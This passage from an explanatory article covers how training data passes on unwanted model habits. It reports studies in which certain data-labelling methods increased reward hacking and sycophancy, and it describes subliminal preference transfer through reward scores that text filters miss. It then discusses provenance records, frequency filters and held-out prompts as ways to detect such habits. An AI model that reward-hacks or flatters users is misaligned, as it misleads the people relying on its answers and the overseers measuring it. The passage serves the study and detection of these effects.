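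The pattern also depends on the model. In the 70-billion-parameter models, the labelling methods increased reward hacking in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama, they raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base version but had almost no effect in the instruction-tuned version. A developer therefore can't assume that results from a small model will hold for the one it plans to release.

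The team also had a separate reward model pick the model's best answers for SFT, much as Meta did for early versions of *Llama 2*. Sycophancy rose in most runs, though only by 1.5 points on average.

### What records, filters and held-out prompts can detect

A useful record of data origin would list the model that wrote each example, the system prompt it was given, and the reward or filter that selected the example. With such records, OpenAI could have found every SFT example written under the Nerdy prompt before it knew which words to look for. But removing those examples wouldn't have removed the whole habit, because it had already spread to answers written without the prompt.

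A model may have influenced a text even when records show that a person wrote it. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model’s Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed more than 700,000 hours of podcast conversation. Words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common in unscripted speech after its release. In an experiment with 496 people, a short chat with a chatbot also led participants to adopt its words.

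Human writing about AI can also affect later models. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports that models with 6.9 billion parameters behaved worse when they were pretrained with extra documents about misaligned AIs. Documents about well-behaved AIs had the opposite effect. A published account of a model's misconduct could therefore influence that model's successors even if developers remove all of its own outputs from the training data.

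Filters work best on habits that somebody has already identified. OpenAI's search for goblins and gremlins would have missed the raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons that the company found when it investigated further. OpenAI also found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so a filter that removed every use of the word would have discarded good data.

Comparing word frequencies between datasets can find habits that nobody has noticed, though habits of tone or judgement are harder to count. Suppose a word appears in 0.1% of one set of 100,000 examples and in 0.15% of another. The counts are 100 and 150, a difference of about three standard errors. If a developer checks 50,000 such words, dozens will differ that much by chance. With a million examples in each set, the difference is about ten standard errors and easy to tell from chance.

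Readers cannot recognise some kinds of influence in the text a model trains on. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), small student models wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers, and a judge model that preferred a particular animal scored them. The students trained only on their own outputs and these scores. In 17 of 48 set-ups, the students' preferences moved measurably towards the judge's animal, including some where they wrote only numbers. When Kim and Choi removed the part of the reward that differed between judges that preferred different animals, the transfer disappeared.

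The effects were small, typically changing the relative probability of two animal names by a few percent, and the researchers detected no transfer from judges of a different model family. Still, the data were on-policy and a text filter would have found nothing wrong with them, while the preference was visible in the judge's scores. Developers can therefore look for unwanted influence by testing the reward as well as the text, which is how OpenAI found the source of the goblins.

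Developers can use prompts kept out of training to detect that a habit has spread, even when nobody knows how. Measuring how often a model mentioned goblins without the Nerdy prompt did this. The test works only for behaviour that someone thinks to measure, and the prompts stay useful only if the model's answers to them never return as training data. Comparing two versions also doesn't show what caused a change, so developers need to retrain with and without the suspected data to find out whether that data caused it.

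Fixed test inputs can hide distribution shift in a system that reads its own outputs. If developers test a new book summariser on section summaries that an older model wrote, they learn how well it handles the older model's writing. To learn how well it will perform in use, they have to let it summarise the whole book from the beginning, working from its own section summaries.
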